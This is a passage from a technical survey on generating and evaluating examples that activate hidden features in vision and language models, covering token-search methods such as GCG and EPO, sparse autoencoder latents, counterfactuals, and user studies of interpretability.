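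Mecke, Buschek and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Lands Between*, studied whether two faces belong to the same person, which is a clearer yes-or-no decision. They generated faces at several points between the codes of two different faces and asked 100 people to compare each one with the first face. They collected 11,200 ratings, ten for each pair of images, and compared them with the decisions of Dlib, a face recognition model.

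| Second face | People judging it the same person | Pairs accepted by Dlib |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 98% | 100% |
| 25% of the way to another face | 59% | 88% |
| 50% of the way | 13% | 35% |
| 75% of the way | 2% | 7% |
| The other face | 2% | 2% |

People were most divided before the halfway point between two codes. If the percentages change evenly between the points tested, people would be split equally about 30% of the way along, and Dlib would accept half the pairs at about 43%. The gap depends partly on Dlib's default threshold, since a stricter one would move its boundary closer to people's. Another model, OpenFace, was stricter than people at the 25% point, where it accepted only 33% of pairs.

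Mecke and colleagues also searched for faces that a recognition model would wrongly accept. They used an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients, over the codes of the same generator. For a given face, the search started from a different person's face and looked for one that the model would rate as very close to the given face. Dlib accepted 99% of the closest matches, but people judged them to show the same person only 31% of the time. The pairs that Dlib rated as much more alike than people did were mostly of children.

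## Generating text that activates a feature in a language model

A program can change a photograph by a tiny amount, but not a sentence, because a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. From these tokens, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next. Its first layer replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. Backpropagation can compute the gradient of a hidden feature with respect to these vectors, but a step along the gradient almost always produces a vector that matches no token.

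An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose a feature responds to descriptions of irregular skin, and we can change only the word "smooth" in the text "The patch has a smooth edge". Each word is one token with a vector (u, w), and the feature's activation is 0.5 + 2u − u² + w.

| Token | Vector (u, w) | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| smooth | (0, 0) | 0.5 |
| ragged | (0.5, 1) | 2.25 |
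| cutting | (2, 0) | 0.5 |

At "smooth" the gradient is (2, 1), so a step of size 0.1 leads to (0.2, 0.1). The nearest token is still "smooth", so rounding undoes the step. If the program instead takes 50 steps before rounding, the vector ends up close to (1, 5) and the activation is 6.5, but the nearest token is "ragged", which gives only 2.25. In a real prompt, the program would have to round a dozen or more vectors at once. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) cites an earlier attempt of this kind on the language model BERT, in which rounding could leave the feature with a low activation.

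A search can stay continuous and avoid rounding if the model itself puts the optimised vectors into words. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) did this for a different task, recovering a hidden instruction, such as one to love cats, from number sequences that a model had written under that instruction. They optimised 128 vectors in place of the instruction, asked the model to repeat its instructions in words, and kept the sentences that best predicted the data. These sentences named the right animal in 18 of 20 cases. Text from a search that replaced tokens one at a time named it in none, although that text predicted the data better than no instruction did.

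### Replacing one token at a time

Most searches for text that activates a hidden feature use the gradient only to suggest replacements. For each position, the program estimates

rise in activation ≈ gradient · (new token's vector − old token's vector)

In the example, the estimate for "cutting" is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4, and the estimate for "ragged" is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. The program then puts each word into the sentence and runs the model.

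| Replacement for "smooth" | Estimated rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| cutting | 4 | 0 |
| ragged | 2 | 1.75 |

The estimate favours "cutting", but "ragged" does better in the full run, so the program keeps "ragged". The estimate for "cutting" is wrong because it assumes that the slope at "smooth" stays the same all the way to the new vector, and replacing a token changes the vector a lot.

*ADAPT* traces this estimate to work by Ebrahimi and colleagues in 2018. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns it into a complete search. The program

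1. starts with a prompt, often of random tokens
2. runs the model forward and backward once to get the gradient at every position
3. lists the tokens with the best estimates, for example the top 512 at each position
4. makes a few dozen copies of the prompt, each with one token replaced by a token from these lists
5. runs the model on every copy, keeps the best, and returns to step 2.

A prompt of 12 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 600,000 single-token replacements. One backward pass gives an estimate of the effect of each, so the program needs only a few dozen full runs of the model per round.

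### Fluency and the trade-off curve

Text that a program chooses only for its activation is usually gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore added a second objective, fluency, measured by how probable a language model finds the text:

maximise: activation − λ × average of −log p(token given the tokens before it)

The average is called the cross-entropy, and a lower value means more predictable text. As with images, the second term acts as a prior, but here it takes almost no extra work, because a language model already computes a probability for any text.

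The best λ differs between features, so evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO) uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10. It keeps one prompt for each value and makes 32 altered copies of each prompt per round. For each λ, it then keeps the best-scoring copy. After 300 rounds, the user gets a trade-off curve of the prompts that no other prompt beats on both activation and fluency.

One of their tests looked for prompts after which Pythia-12B, an open language model, would predict the word "dog". They rejected any prompt containing "dog", because the search otherwise tended to repeat it. These are three points from the curve:

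| Logit of "dog" minus its best rival's | Perplexity | Text |
|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
| 3.24 | 208 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| 4.62 | 18,840 | canine reading Bh triv … |

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy. In the Pile, a large text collection used to train the model, 12-token passages have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. One standard deviation above the average is a perplexity of about 121, so the first text is in the normal range, the second is somewhat unusual, and the third is far outside it.

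Thompson and colleagues studied one hidden unit by running EPO 60 times from different random prompts. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases to do with examples, including "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Combinations that few real texts contain, such as "ie for example", also worked. At a cross-entropy of 4, the generated prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the highest-activating passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. But many unrelated prompts produced activations below 5, so the prompts that activated the unit most didn't show everything it responded to.

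The results varied greatly between runs, with a highest activation of 2.4 in one and 10.2 in another. Thompson and colleagues explain that a search that replaces one token at a time can get stuck when a word consists of two tokens, because changing either one alone produces nonsense. The advantage over real text also depended on how strange the prompts could be. For random directions in the model's activations, EPO beat a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile when they set no limit on cross-entropy, but did slightly worse than the scan when they set a limit of 6.

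### Searching for sparse autoencoder latents

*ADAPT* applies token replacement to sparse autoencoder latents and tries to avoid the dead ends. It first searches without gradients, starting from many single tokens. It repeatedly adds tokens that the model considers likely, either at the end or in the middle, and keeps the prompts that activate the latent most. It then improves ten prompts over 25 rounds. In each round, it is equally likely to use replacements suggested by the gradient or replacements drawn from the model's predictions. The prompts are divided into three groups, and each group keeps its best prompts even if another group has better ones, so that the search doesn't end with ten versions of the same text.

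The tests used 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The new method reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, EPO on 78.6%, and BEAST, which searches without gradients, on 84.0%. GCG did relatively well in the early layers and BEAST in the last ones, which may explain why combining the two approaches helped.

An analysis of 50 latents found that the gradient estimates were a weak guide to which token replacements would raise the activation. Replacements that raised it were spread almost evenly over GCG's shortlist, though the largest improvements were more common near the top. The estimates also undervalued many useful tokens, especially punctuation and formatting. Results also depended on chance, and among 50 mostly difficult latents, GCG runs from the same starting prompt typically ended with activations that differed by a fifth of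 the highest activation in real text.

Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations. Three raters, one of them an author, scored how interpretable the prompts for 60 latents were, from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches real examples). GCG's ratings were about the same with and without the penalty, while the new method's were significantly higher. The raters saw a description of each latent and real examples beforehand, so their scores don't show whether someone could work out an unknown feature from the prompt alone.

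Fluency matters more when people want text that could plausibly occur. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 205 latents but counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Under this rule, EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents, whereas in *ADAPT*, which ignored fluency when scoring, GCG beat EPO on 63.2%. Much of the reversal is probably because most of GCG's prompts fell outside the permitted range, though the latents and settings also differed.

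Graham and colleagues also improved EPO by having a second language model repair the text. In one version, the program keeps the tokens that activate the latent most, plus some others chosen at random, and the second model rewrites the rest. Several tokens can then change together, and this version beat ordinary EPO on 60% of latents. All versions of EPO beat the best real examples on about 95% or more of latents.

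The generated prompts showed that some latents had poor descriptions. One latent's published description was misleading, because the latent mostly responded to the number "1". GPT-4o, which wrote its prompts from the description and real examples, failed to activate this latent strongly, while EPO succeeded. For another latent, the best real examples mentioned recent celebrities, but EPO got higher activations with famous people from the past.

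### Training a model to write the examples

The most recent approach trains a model to write text for any given direction in a language model's activations, instead of using an input gradient. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) first trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on pairs of directions and matching texts. They then rewarded the copy according to the cosine similarity between a given direction and the activations that its text produced in the original model.

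They compared it with other methods on activations from real text that it had not seen in training. On the 64 targets for which they ran every method, the average similarities were:

| Method | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Trained writer, best of eight texts | 0.81 |
| Best passage among 10 million tokens | 0.56 |
| EPO | 0.40 |
| GCG | 0.39 |

GCG took 82 times as much computing time per target as generating 64 texts with the trained writer, and EPO took 280 times as much. These figures exclude the computing time needed to train the writer, so a gradient search may still take less in total for someone interested in one or two features. The comparison also doesn't include the hybrid search from *ADAPT*.

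The writer did less well on sparse autoencoder latents. With eight attempts, it activated 89% of 512 latents, but it activated only about three in ten more strongly than the best real passage did. Even with 64 attempts, it failed to activate 6.5% of the latents. It failed on 29% of latents related to lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of those related to topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that a direction alone may not contain enough information about the context in which list and table latents are active.

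Its texts were also too alike. When another language model used them to describe each latent, the descriptions covered only 38% of new passages that activated that latent, compared with 71% for descriptions based on real passages. The reward favours the single best match and has no term for variety.

### Minimal pairs as boundary cases

For text, a boundary example is more naturally a pair of sentences than a single one. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ by one token, one above a chosen threshold for the feature and the other below it. In the invented example, "smooth edge" and "ragged edge" form a minimal pair for any threshold between 0.5 and 2.25. There may be no sentence exactly on the threshold, and the program can't keep halving the distance between two sentences as it can with photographs.

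Several methods find such pairs for the output of a text classifier. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) describes HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al., 2018), which uses gradients to replace tokens until the class changes. *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (2020) points out that the new sentence may not preserve the original's content. MiCE, as *CREST* (2023) describes it, uses the gradient only to choose which words to remove. A language model fills the gaps, and a binary search looks for the smallest edit that still changes the class. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model make the whole edit, then prompts the model for a version closer to the original, giving it feedback such as the classifier's confidence.

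For hidden features, the closest work is *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* by Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025). They looked for a single token that would switch a chosen latent on or off when it replaced a token in the text or was added at the end. A latent is either on or off, which gives no useful gradient, so the program computes gradients for a smooth substitute and then checks whether the latent switched.

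They wanted to test how easily someone could manipulate the latents, and found that tiny changes often succeeded while hardly affecting the language model's own activations. Such a pair may therefore reveal more about the sparse autoencoder than about the language model. A reader can always see which token changed, which isn't true of the change in an adversarial photograph. But the new token may have no sensible connection with the feature, and limiting the search to one token doesn't guarantee that the sentence stays natural.

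Graham and colleagues nearly produced fluent pairs in another test, in which EPO rewrote one sentence of a short story to change the model's prediction of the next word. In a story about a healthcare plan, the goal was to make the model predict "rash" instead of "sound". EPO wrote a sentence about shingles and fever, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. The edit shows that the model's prediction depends on both meanings of the word, but because the whole sentence changed, the test can't identify which token was decisive.

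No published method appears to use gradients to generate fluent minimal pairs for a hidden feature and give them to people to study. GCG and EPO could supply candidates, because every copy they test differs from its parent by one token. Thompson and colleagues' published results contain a few such pairs, though they weren't looking for them. After "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a", the logit of "dog" is 1.58 below the highest logit of any other token. Replacing the final "a" with "your" puts it 0.97 above the next highest, which makes "dog" the model's most likely continuation.

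## Whether generated examples help people

People can find a generated image meaningful and still learn nothing true about the network from it. Researchers therefore test whether generated examples help by giving people tasks with right answers. In a prediction task, a person studies examples of what a unit responds to and predicts how it will respond to a new photograph. In a fault-finding task, the person uses the examples to find a flaw in the network, such as classifying anything behind a wire fence as a llama. In a learning task, the person learns from the examples and then classifies new cases alone. People can do well on one task and badly on another. For example, a doctor might learn to recognise melanomas from a network's images without learning when that network makes mistakes.

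### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested ten people on channels of GoogLeNet. For each channel, participants saw nine reference images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. Between these were two new ImageNet photographs, one with extremely high activation for that channel and one with extremely low activation. Participants chose the photograph they thought activated the channel strongly, then learned whether they were right. Random guesses would be correct 50% of the time.

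The reference images were either generated, using the method from *Feature Visualization*, or real photographs. The researchers had intended the photographs as a simple baseline for the generated images to beat. With no reference images, participants' accuracy was close to chance. They were right 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with photographs. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

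A second experiment, with 23 people, varied how many reference images they saw:

| Reference images | Generated | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strong | about 65% | 73% |
| Nine strong and nine weak | 72% | 91% |

The last row repeats the conditions of the first experiment, but accuracy with generated images is ten points lower, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction was the same in every condition. Participants who knew convolutional networks did no better than others. Choosing channels with especially clear generated images, as publications often do, raised accuracy only slightly, and the difference was not significant. Some participants said the generated images were exhausting to interpret.

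The photographs had one obvious advantage because the questions also used photographs. If the nine photographs that activate a channel most strongly all show dogs, the tenth probably does too, so a participant can pick the dog without knowing whether the channel responds to fur, snouts or ears. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how networks behave on natural images. That is a fair defence of the task, but high accuracy may only mean that people recognise the kind of photograph in which a feature occurs.

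### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is covered

Generated images should help more than photographs when people have to separate a feature from its usual surroundings. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in photographs with dogs' faces, but a search can produce eyes alone if the unit responds only to eyes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by covering parts of photographs.

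Researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square 90 pixels wide hiding part of the picture. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy that activated the channel more. The experiments included 323 crowd workers in total, with 50 for each kind of reference image in the main comparison.

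Crowd workers were right 67% of the time with generated images and 60% with no reference images. Their accuracy was also 66% or 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and generated images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Two of the researchers did the same task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low accuracy.

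Simple rules that ignore the channel did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave 63% accuracy, and so did always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. The generated images therefore improved people's accuracy by only about four points over what they could have achieved by looking for the main object.

The blurred photographs nearly showed people the answer in each reference image, but they didn't help more either. This suggests that the task itself was part of the difficulty. A square of fixed size may hide only some of what a channel responds to, or hide other things too. Accuracy was also high for one channel that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but close to chance for many others.

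### Larger and more robust networks

Both studies used GoogLeNet, for which researchers had spent years tuning the generation method. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph choice test on nine networks. The largest had about 13 times as many weights as GoogLeNet, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

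With photographs as references, people were about 80% accurate for all the networks. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, and neither more weights nor more training images made units easier to predict. With generated references, accuracy tended to be lower for the networks that classified better. Photographs helped more than generated images wherever the researchers compared the two. The researchers didn't generate images for the vision transformers because they found a step in the existing method hard to justify.

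The gap between generated images and photographs was smaller for a robust version of ResNet-50. Its generated images led to significantly better predictions than those from the ordinary ResNet-50, as one would expect if robust gradients follow features that people can see. Photographs were still far more helpful.

All of these figures come from the easiest version of the task, in which one photograph is from the top of a unit's activation range and the other is from the bottom. When Zimmermann and colleagues used pairs with less extreme activations, accuracy dropped sharply. This matters for boundary examples because inputs near a boundary differ least in activation.

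### Right answers by elimination

People can also get these questions right without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weak reference images show corn and one of the two new photographs shows corn, the answer is probably the other one. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by replacing the strong reference images with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (46 participants).

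In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. But ResNet-50's score was 23 points above its baseline and the transformer's was about 26 points above its own, so the transformer ranks higher when the two are compared by improvement over baseline.

Elimination may also explain some of the advantage of photographs over generated images, since a real picture of corn is easier to rule out than a generated picture of whatever a unit doesn't respond to. But it can't explain all of the advantage, because photographs were still ahead by about eight points when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strong image and no weak ones.

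### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people can't solve by eliminating a wrong option. In the first, people click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to be. In the second, they describe the feature in their own words. The features are sparse autoencoder latents from six vision transformers. The researchers chose latents that mattered to the network's classification of particular photographs. In May 2026 they reported about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

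A heat map estimates how much each part of the photograph contributes to the latent's activation. Let p be the fraction of pixels with a lower heat-map value than the one clicked, and m the same fraction for a pixel of average value. The score is

p / (2m) if p is below m

0.5 + (p − m) / (2(1 − m)) otherwise

If m is 0.7, a click at p = 0.85 scores 0.75 and a click at p = 0.35 scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but 0.5 is the score for clicking on a pixel of average value. Random clicks spread evenly over the picture would average 0.4 in this example. The more a feature is concentrated in one place, the higher m tends to be and the lower random clicks score, so this difference doesn't favour networks with concentrated features.

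The table gives median scores for pointing, multiplied by 100. Agreement measures how similarly people described the same feature, and confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Network | Training | Pointing | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
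| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All the networks except ViT-S are similar in size. ViT-B came first in both pointing and agreement, although the newer networks classify photographs more accurately. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with a different kind of heat map, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. The advantage of older training is therefore less certain than it first appeared.

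People found features easier to locate and describe when the activation was concentrated in a small part of the image. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between this concentration and the pointing score was 0.91. Six networks is a very small sample, but the link is plausible because someone looking at a feature spread over a whole scene has to guess what all the activating areas share.

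DINOv2 scored highest on confidence and lowest on pointing and agreement. People can interpret a picture quickly and confidently but still be wrong, so asking them whether an explanation makes sense to them may be misleading.

This study can't show whether generated images help. Participants always saw a generated image, made by the fixed-magnitude method, together with nine photographs and their heat maps. They may have relied on the photographs and ignored the generated image. Comparing them with a group that saw everything except the generated image would show what that image contributed.

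### Learning from counterfactual examples

Counterfactual examples should help people make a different kind of prediction, about what would change the network's answer, but one example may not be enough. In the skin network, an edit from (0.2, 0.4) to just past (0.6, 0.4) makes the patch irregular by raising its roughness alone. A person who saw only this edit would not learn that raising asymmetry to just past 0.8 has the same effect. Bove and co-workers tested this idea with loan applications in 2023. According to Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, people who could explore several counterfactuals understood the system better and were more satisfied than people who saw one.

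Kölmel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn more when they can control how a program generates counterfactuals. The 64 participants studied technical subjects, and most knew little about methods of explaining AI. The examples were rows of invented numbers labelled A to F, presented without any context. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the program found counterfactuals by random mutation and selection. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about images or about examples made with gradients.

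Each participant had 30 minutes to explore ten rows and could request sets of ten counterfactuals for a row as often as they liked. One group used fixed settings, a second got settings that the program changed at random, and a third could use sliders to make the program change some columns less often or not at all. Afterwards, everyone said which columns affected the outcome, classified new rows, and chose the change most likely to reverse a classification.

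| Group | Understanding, out of 10 | Belief that they understood, 1 to 7 | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 7.73 | 4.27 | 63 |
| Random settings | 7.67 | 3.52 | 99 |
| Own settings | 7.43 | 3.05 | 124 |

The exploration score is the number of rows a person selected plus the number of sets of counterfactuals they requested. People with sliders explored about twice as much as people with fixed settings, but understood no more. They also reported more frustration and were less sure that they understood the algorithm.

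Every group saw counterfactuals, so this null result concerns only the effect of adding control. The problem was also easy, with only five possible causes, two of them irrelevant. Most people scored well, which left little room for the sliders to help. Choosing which features to hold fixed might matter more with photographs, where an edit can alter thousands of pixels.

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues) describes an image test that comes closer to measuring whether people know where a boundary lies. A program changes a photograph one object at a time, for example by removing a bed, until the classifier's label changes. It chooses the objects by their meaning and uses no gradient. Volunteers look through the series and mark the step where they think the label should change, and the researchers compare that with the step where the classifier's label changed.

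On street scenes, such edits changed the answers of two convolutional networks in 84.8% to 88.9% of cases, and the pictures deteriorated as the edits accumulated. Spanos and colleagues conclude that these networks don't reason in terms of objects as people do. They may be right, but a failed edit is weak evidence for this, because the program that repainted the picture may have caused the failure. If removing a bed leaves a bed-shaped smear, a network that relies on detecting beds might still give the same answer.

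### Finding planted faults

Photographs are less likely to outperform generated examples when the task is to find a fault. Someone who looks only at photographs from a collection can't discover what the network would do with something the collection doesn't contain. In the skin network with a third input, a single gradient step shows that a small change to x3 could reverse the classification. The strongest photographs for "irregular" wouldn't show this, because x3 would be 0.5 in all of them.

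Real faults make poor tests because nobody has a complete list of them. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) instead planted faults called trojans. A trojan is a rule added during training that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever an image contains a certain trigger. Their benchmark has 12 trojans of three types, whose triggers are a small patch pasted into the image, a visual style applied to the whole image, or an ordinary object in it. An explanation succeeds if it helps people identify the trigger.

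The researchers first tried 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. These often failed to reveal the trigger even on images that contained it, and someone looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have such images. They then tested seven methods that generate images without data, and developed two new versions of the one that worked best.

In a 2024 competition, other researchers tried to help crowd workers find the same trojans. The organisers' report, *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describes four entries and a new record on the benchmark, but concludes that reliably helping people diagnose trojans was still difficult.

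A trojan is in some ways easier to find than a natural fault. It has a single trigger that people can recognise and name, the trigger strongly affects the output, and the people searching know there is something to find. None of this is true when a network relies slightly too much on the lighting in one hospital's photographs. Finding trojans would therefore be a minimum requirement for a fault-finding method.

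### Teaching people with a robust network

In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used gradients to teach people unfamiliar categories. Some of the same researchers had earlier used a robust network's gradients to make people misidentify animals. *L-WISE* instead uses a robust ResNet-50 to make each image a clearer example of its correct class.

They first checked two assumptions by showing people photographs of 16 familiar kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. The robust network's logit for the correct class predicted fairly well which photographs people would identify correctly, so the program can use it to rank images by difficulty. Altering photographs to raise that logit also made them easier to identify. Accuracy rose from 75% on the originals to 84% on the most strongly altered versions, with larger gains on difficult photographs. Three standard tools for improving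 light and contrast had no significant effect on accuracy, although they changed the pixels more.

For the teaching experiments, the program alters an image x by searching for

the change d, with norm at most ε, that maximises [logit of the correct class − average logit of the other classes], measured at x + d

This method is activation maximisation that starts from a real photograph and limits how far the result can differ from it. For one species of moth, it enlarged the spots on the wings.

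People trained on eight blocks of 16 images. They guessed the class of each image and then saw the right answer. The program reduced the enhancement and admitted more difficult images as training went on:

| Block | Enhancement limit ε | Images allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | easiest 10% |
| 2 | 4 | easiest 25% |
| 3 | 2 | easiest 40% |
| 4 | 1 | easiest 55% |
| 5 | 0.5 | easiest 70% |
| 6 | 0.25 | easiest 85% |
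| 7 and 8 | 0 | all |

A control group saw unaltered images chosen at random. Both groups then took a test, without feedback, on 40 new unaltered images, also chosen at random. In most of the experiments, the classes had arbitrary Greek names so that nobody could guess from them what to look for. The experiments covered four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and harmless or precancerous colon tissue.

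Compared with the control group, L-WISE increased accuracy above chance by 57.6% for moths, 72.3% for skin lesions and 33.1% for tissue. Training took 20%, 23% and 22% less time, respectively. Everyone saw the same number of images, so the time saved came from quicker answers.

The percentage gains sound larger than the differences in accuracy. For skin lesions, where chance is 25%, the control group got 38% right and the L-WISE group got 47%. That is about 22 points above chance instead of 13, but the L-WISE group still misclassified more than half of the lesions. For moths, accuracy was 60% with L-WISE and 47% without it. These are good results for 10 to 15 minutes of training, but the test came straight afterwards, so the figures don't measure how much people would remember a week later.

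The test also used the correct labels rather than the network's answers, so it shows that the images helped people learn about moths and lesions, not that people learned how the network classifies them. If the network wrongly called some moles melanomas, someone who learned well with L-WISE might disagree with the network about those moles.

### Choosing easy images or altering them

L-WISE combines easier images, altered images and an easy-to-hard order, and any of these could have produced the gain. Talbot and colleagues tested them separately on moths and skin lesions, with about 30 people in most groups and about 60 in each control group. The shuffled versions used the same selection or the same alterations, but without the easy-to-hard order.

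| Training | Moths correct | Minutes | Lesions correct | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 47% | 14.0 | 38% | 13.5 |
| Altered images, strongest first | 58% | 11.8 | 45% | 13.1 |
| Altered images, shuffled | 53% | 15.1 | 39% | 13.3 |
| Easy images first | 49% | 13.9 | 44% | 11.5 |
| Easy images, shuffled | 58% | 12.6 | 45% | 11.0 |
| L-WISE | 60% | 11.1 | 47% | 10.5 |

Altered images worked better when the strongest alterations came first. When the program shuffled the images, the gain for moths halved, and the gain for lesions was too small to be significant. Perhaps people who still see exaggerated wing spots late in training keep expecting them, while people who see them early have time to adjust.

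For unaltered images, the order didn't help. People who saw the easy images shuffled did as well on lesions as people who saw them in order, and significantly better on moths. The benefit seems to have come from seeing more easy images overall, not from seeing them first.

The full method got the highest accuracy on both subjects, but it was not significantly better than altered images alone or shuffled easy images alone. Choosing easy photographs requires only the network's logit for each one, not gradients or generated images. A teacher with a large labelled collection could therefore get most of the improvement in accuracy by leaving out the difficult cases for a while. Alteration is more useful when there are few photographs to choose from. Combining the two saved about 5% or 6% in time compared with the next fastest group.

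Both techniques can also give a false idea of how varied a class is. Talbot and colleagues noticed that strongly enhanced harmless moles tended to become smooth, even blobs. This shows a real difference from melanomas, which often have irregular borders, but hides how much harmless moles differ from each other. Most of the lesion photographs also showed pale skin, so people might learn from the enhanced images what melanoma looks like on pale skin and be worse prepared for patients with darker skin.

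### Clear or borderline cases for teaching

Psychologists had asked similar questions without neural networks. In *When Does Fading Enhance Perceptual Category Learning?*, Pashler and Mozer (2013) studied fading, in which training starts with exaggerated differences between categories and gradually reduces them. When the items differed in only one respect, such as the length of a line, fading made training easier but didn't improve results on the final test. When the lines also varied in irrelevant ways, fading improved the test results too. In another experiment, people judged how strong a colour was while its hue and brightness also varied. Fading helped, but the benefit disappeared after feedback stopped.

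This fits what Talbot and colleagues found with altered images. A person comparing two lines already knows what to look at and only has to learn where the division lies, while someone looking at moths has to find the relevant spots among many differences in colour, pose and background. Exaggerating the spots makes them easier to find.

Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved Classification of Mammograms Following Idealized Training*, trained two groups of people to tell normal breast scans from scans with tumours. One group saw only scans that earlier participants had found relatively unambiguous, while the other saw a realistic mixture covering the full range. The first group did better on a test that included difficult scans, though it had trouble with scans very unlike those in its training.

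According to Hornsby and Love, training on clear cases helps because people classify a new case by recalling a few similar ones, and which ones they recall varies. Suppose 70% of patches with a certain roughness are irregular. A person who recalls one such patch at random and copies its label will answer "irregular" 70% of the time and be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58), whereas someone who always answers "irregular" will be right 70% of the time. Training on clear cases removes the contradictory memories and moves people towards always giving the more likely answer.

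This argument is weaker when the aim is to learn a network's categories. The network labels the same patch the same way every time, so its boundary cases don't have contradictory labels, although people may still confuse two patches that look alike. Clear cases alone also don't show exactly where the boundary is. The two networks with scores x and x³, for example, have boundaries at 0.50 and 0.79. Suppose a person sees only regular patches up to 0.3 and irregular ones from 0.9, and places the boundary halfway, at 0.6. They would misjudge a tenth of the range for the first network and nearly a fifth for the second. Seeing one boundary example from each network would correct both errors.

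Clear cases therefore suit people who don't yet know which features matter. Once they know the feature, borderline cases can help them find the dividing point. A borderline image is useful only if it looks borderline, and many of the digits that Wei and colleagues generated did not. None of these teaching experiments used generated boundary examples. A direct test would show two groups the same clear images, show one group additional pairs of images from either side of the network's boundary, and ask both groups to predict the network's answers to new photographs.

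## When a generated example misrepresents the network

User studies measure how well people predict a network's responses after looking at generated images. When someone gets a prediction wrong, the score doesn't show whether they misread the image or the image misrepresented the network. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tests the images without human participants, by checking whether a network processes a generated image of a class in the same way as real photographs of that class.

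### Comparing activations layer by layer

Photographs of cats have paws, fur and whiskers in common, so they should activate some of the same hidden units when they produce a high "cat" logit. A good generated cat should activate those units too. If it produces a high logit through different units, it shows little about how the network recognises real cats.

To compare two images at one layer, Geirhos and colleagues rank all the layer's activations for each image and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. Suppose a layer has four units. One photograph gives activations of 5, 1, 3 and 0, and another gives 9, 2, 4 and 1. The units rank in the same order for both photographs, so the correlation is 1. A generated image with activations of 6, 20, 0 and 2 has a correlation of 0 with both.

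Even unrelated photographs may have similar activations, so the check needs two baselines:

similarity score = (g − d) / (s − d)

Here g is the average correlation between generated images and photographs of the same class, s is the average between two photographs of the same class, and d is the average between photographs of different classes. A generated lemon scores 1 if it resembles photographs of lemons as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

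Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on 138 layers and sub-layers of GoogLeNet. They chose ten classes at random, generated ten images for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. They estimated that comparing every pair of photographs would take about 1,800 years, so they calculated only a sample of the correlations.

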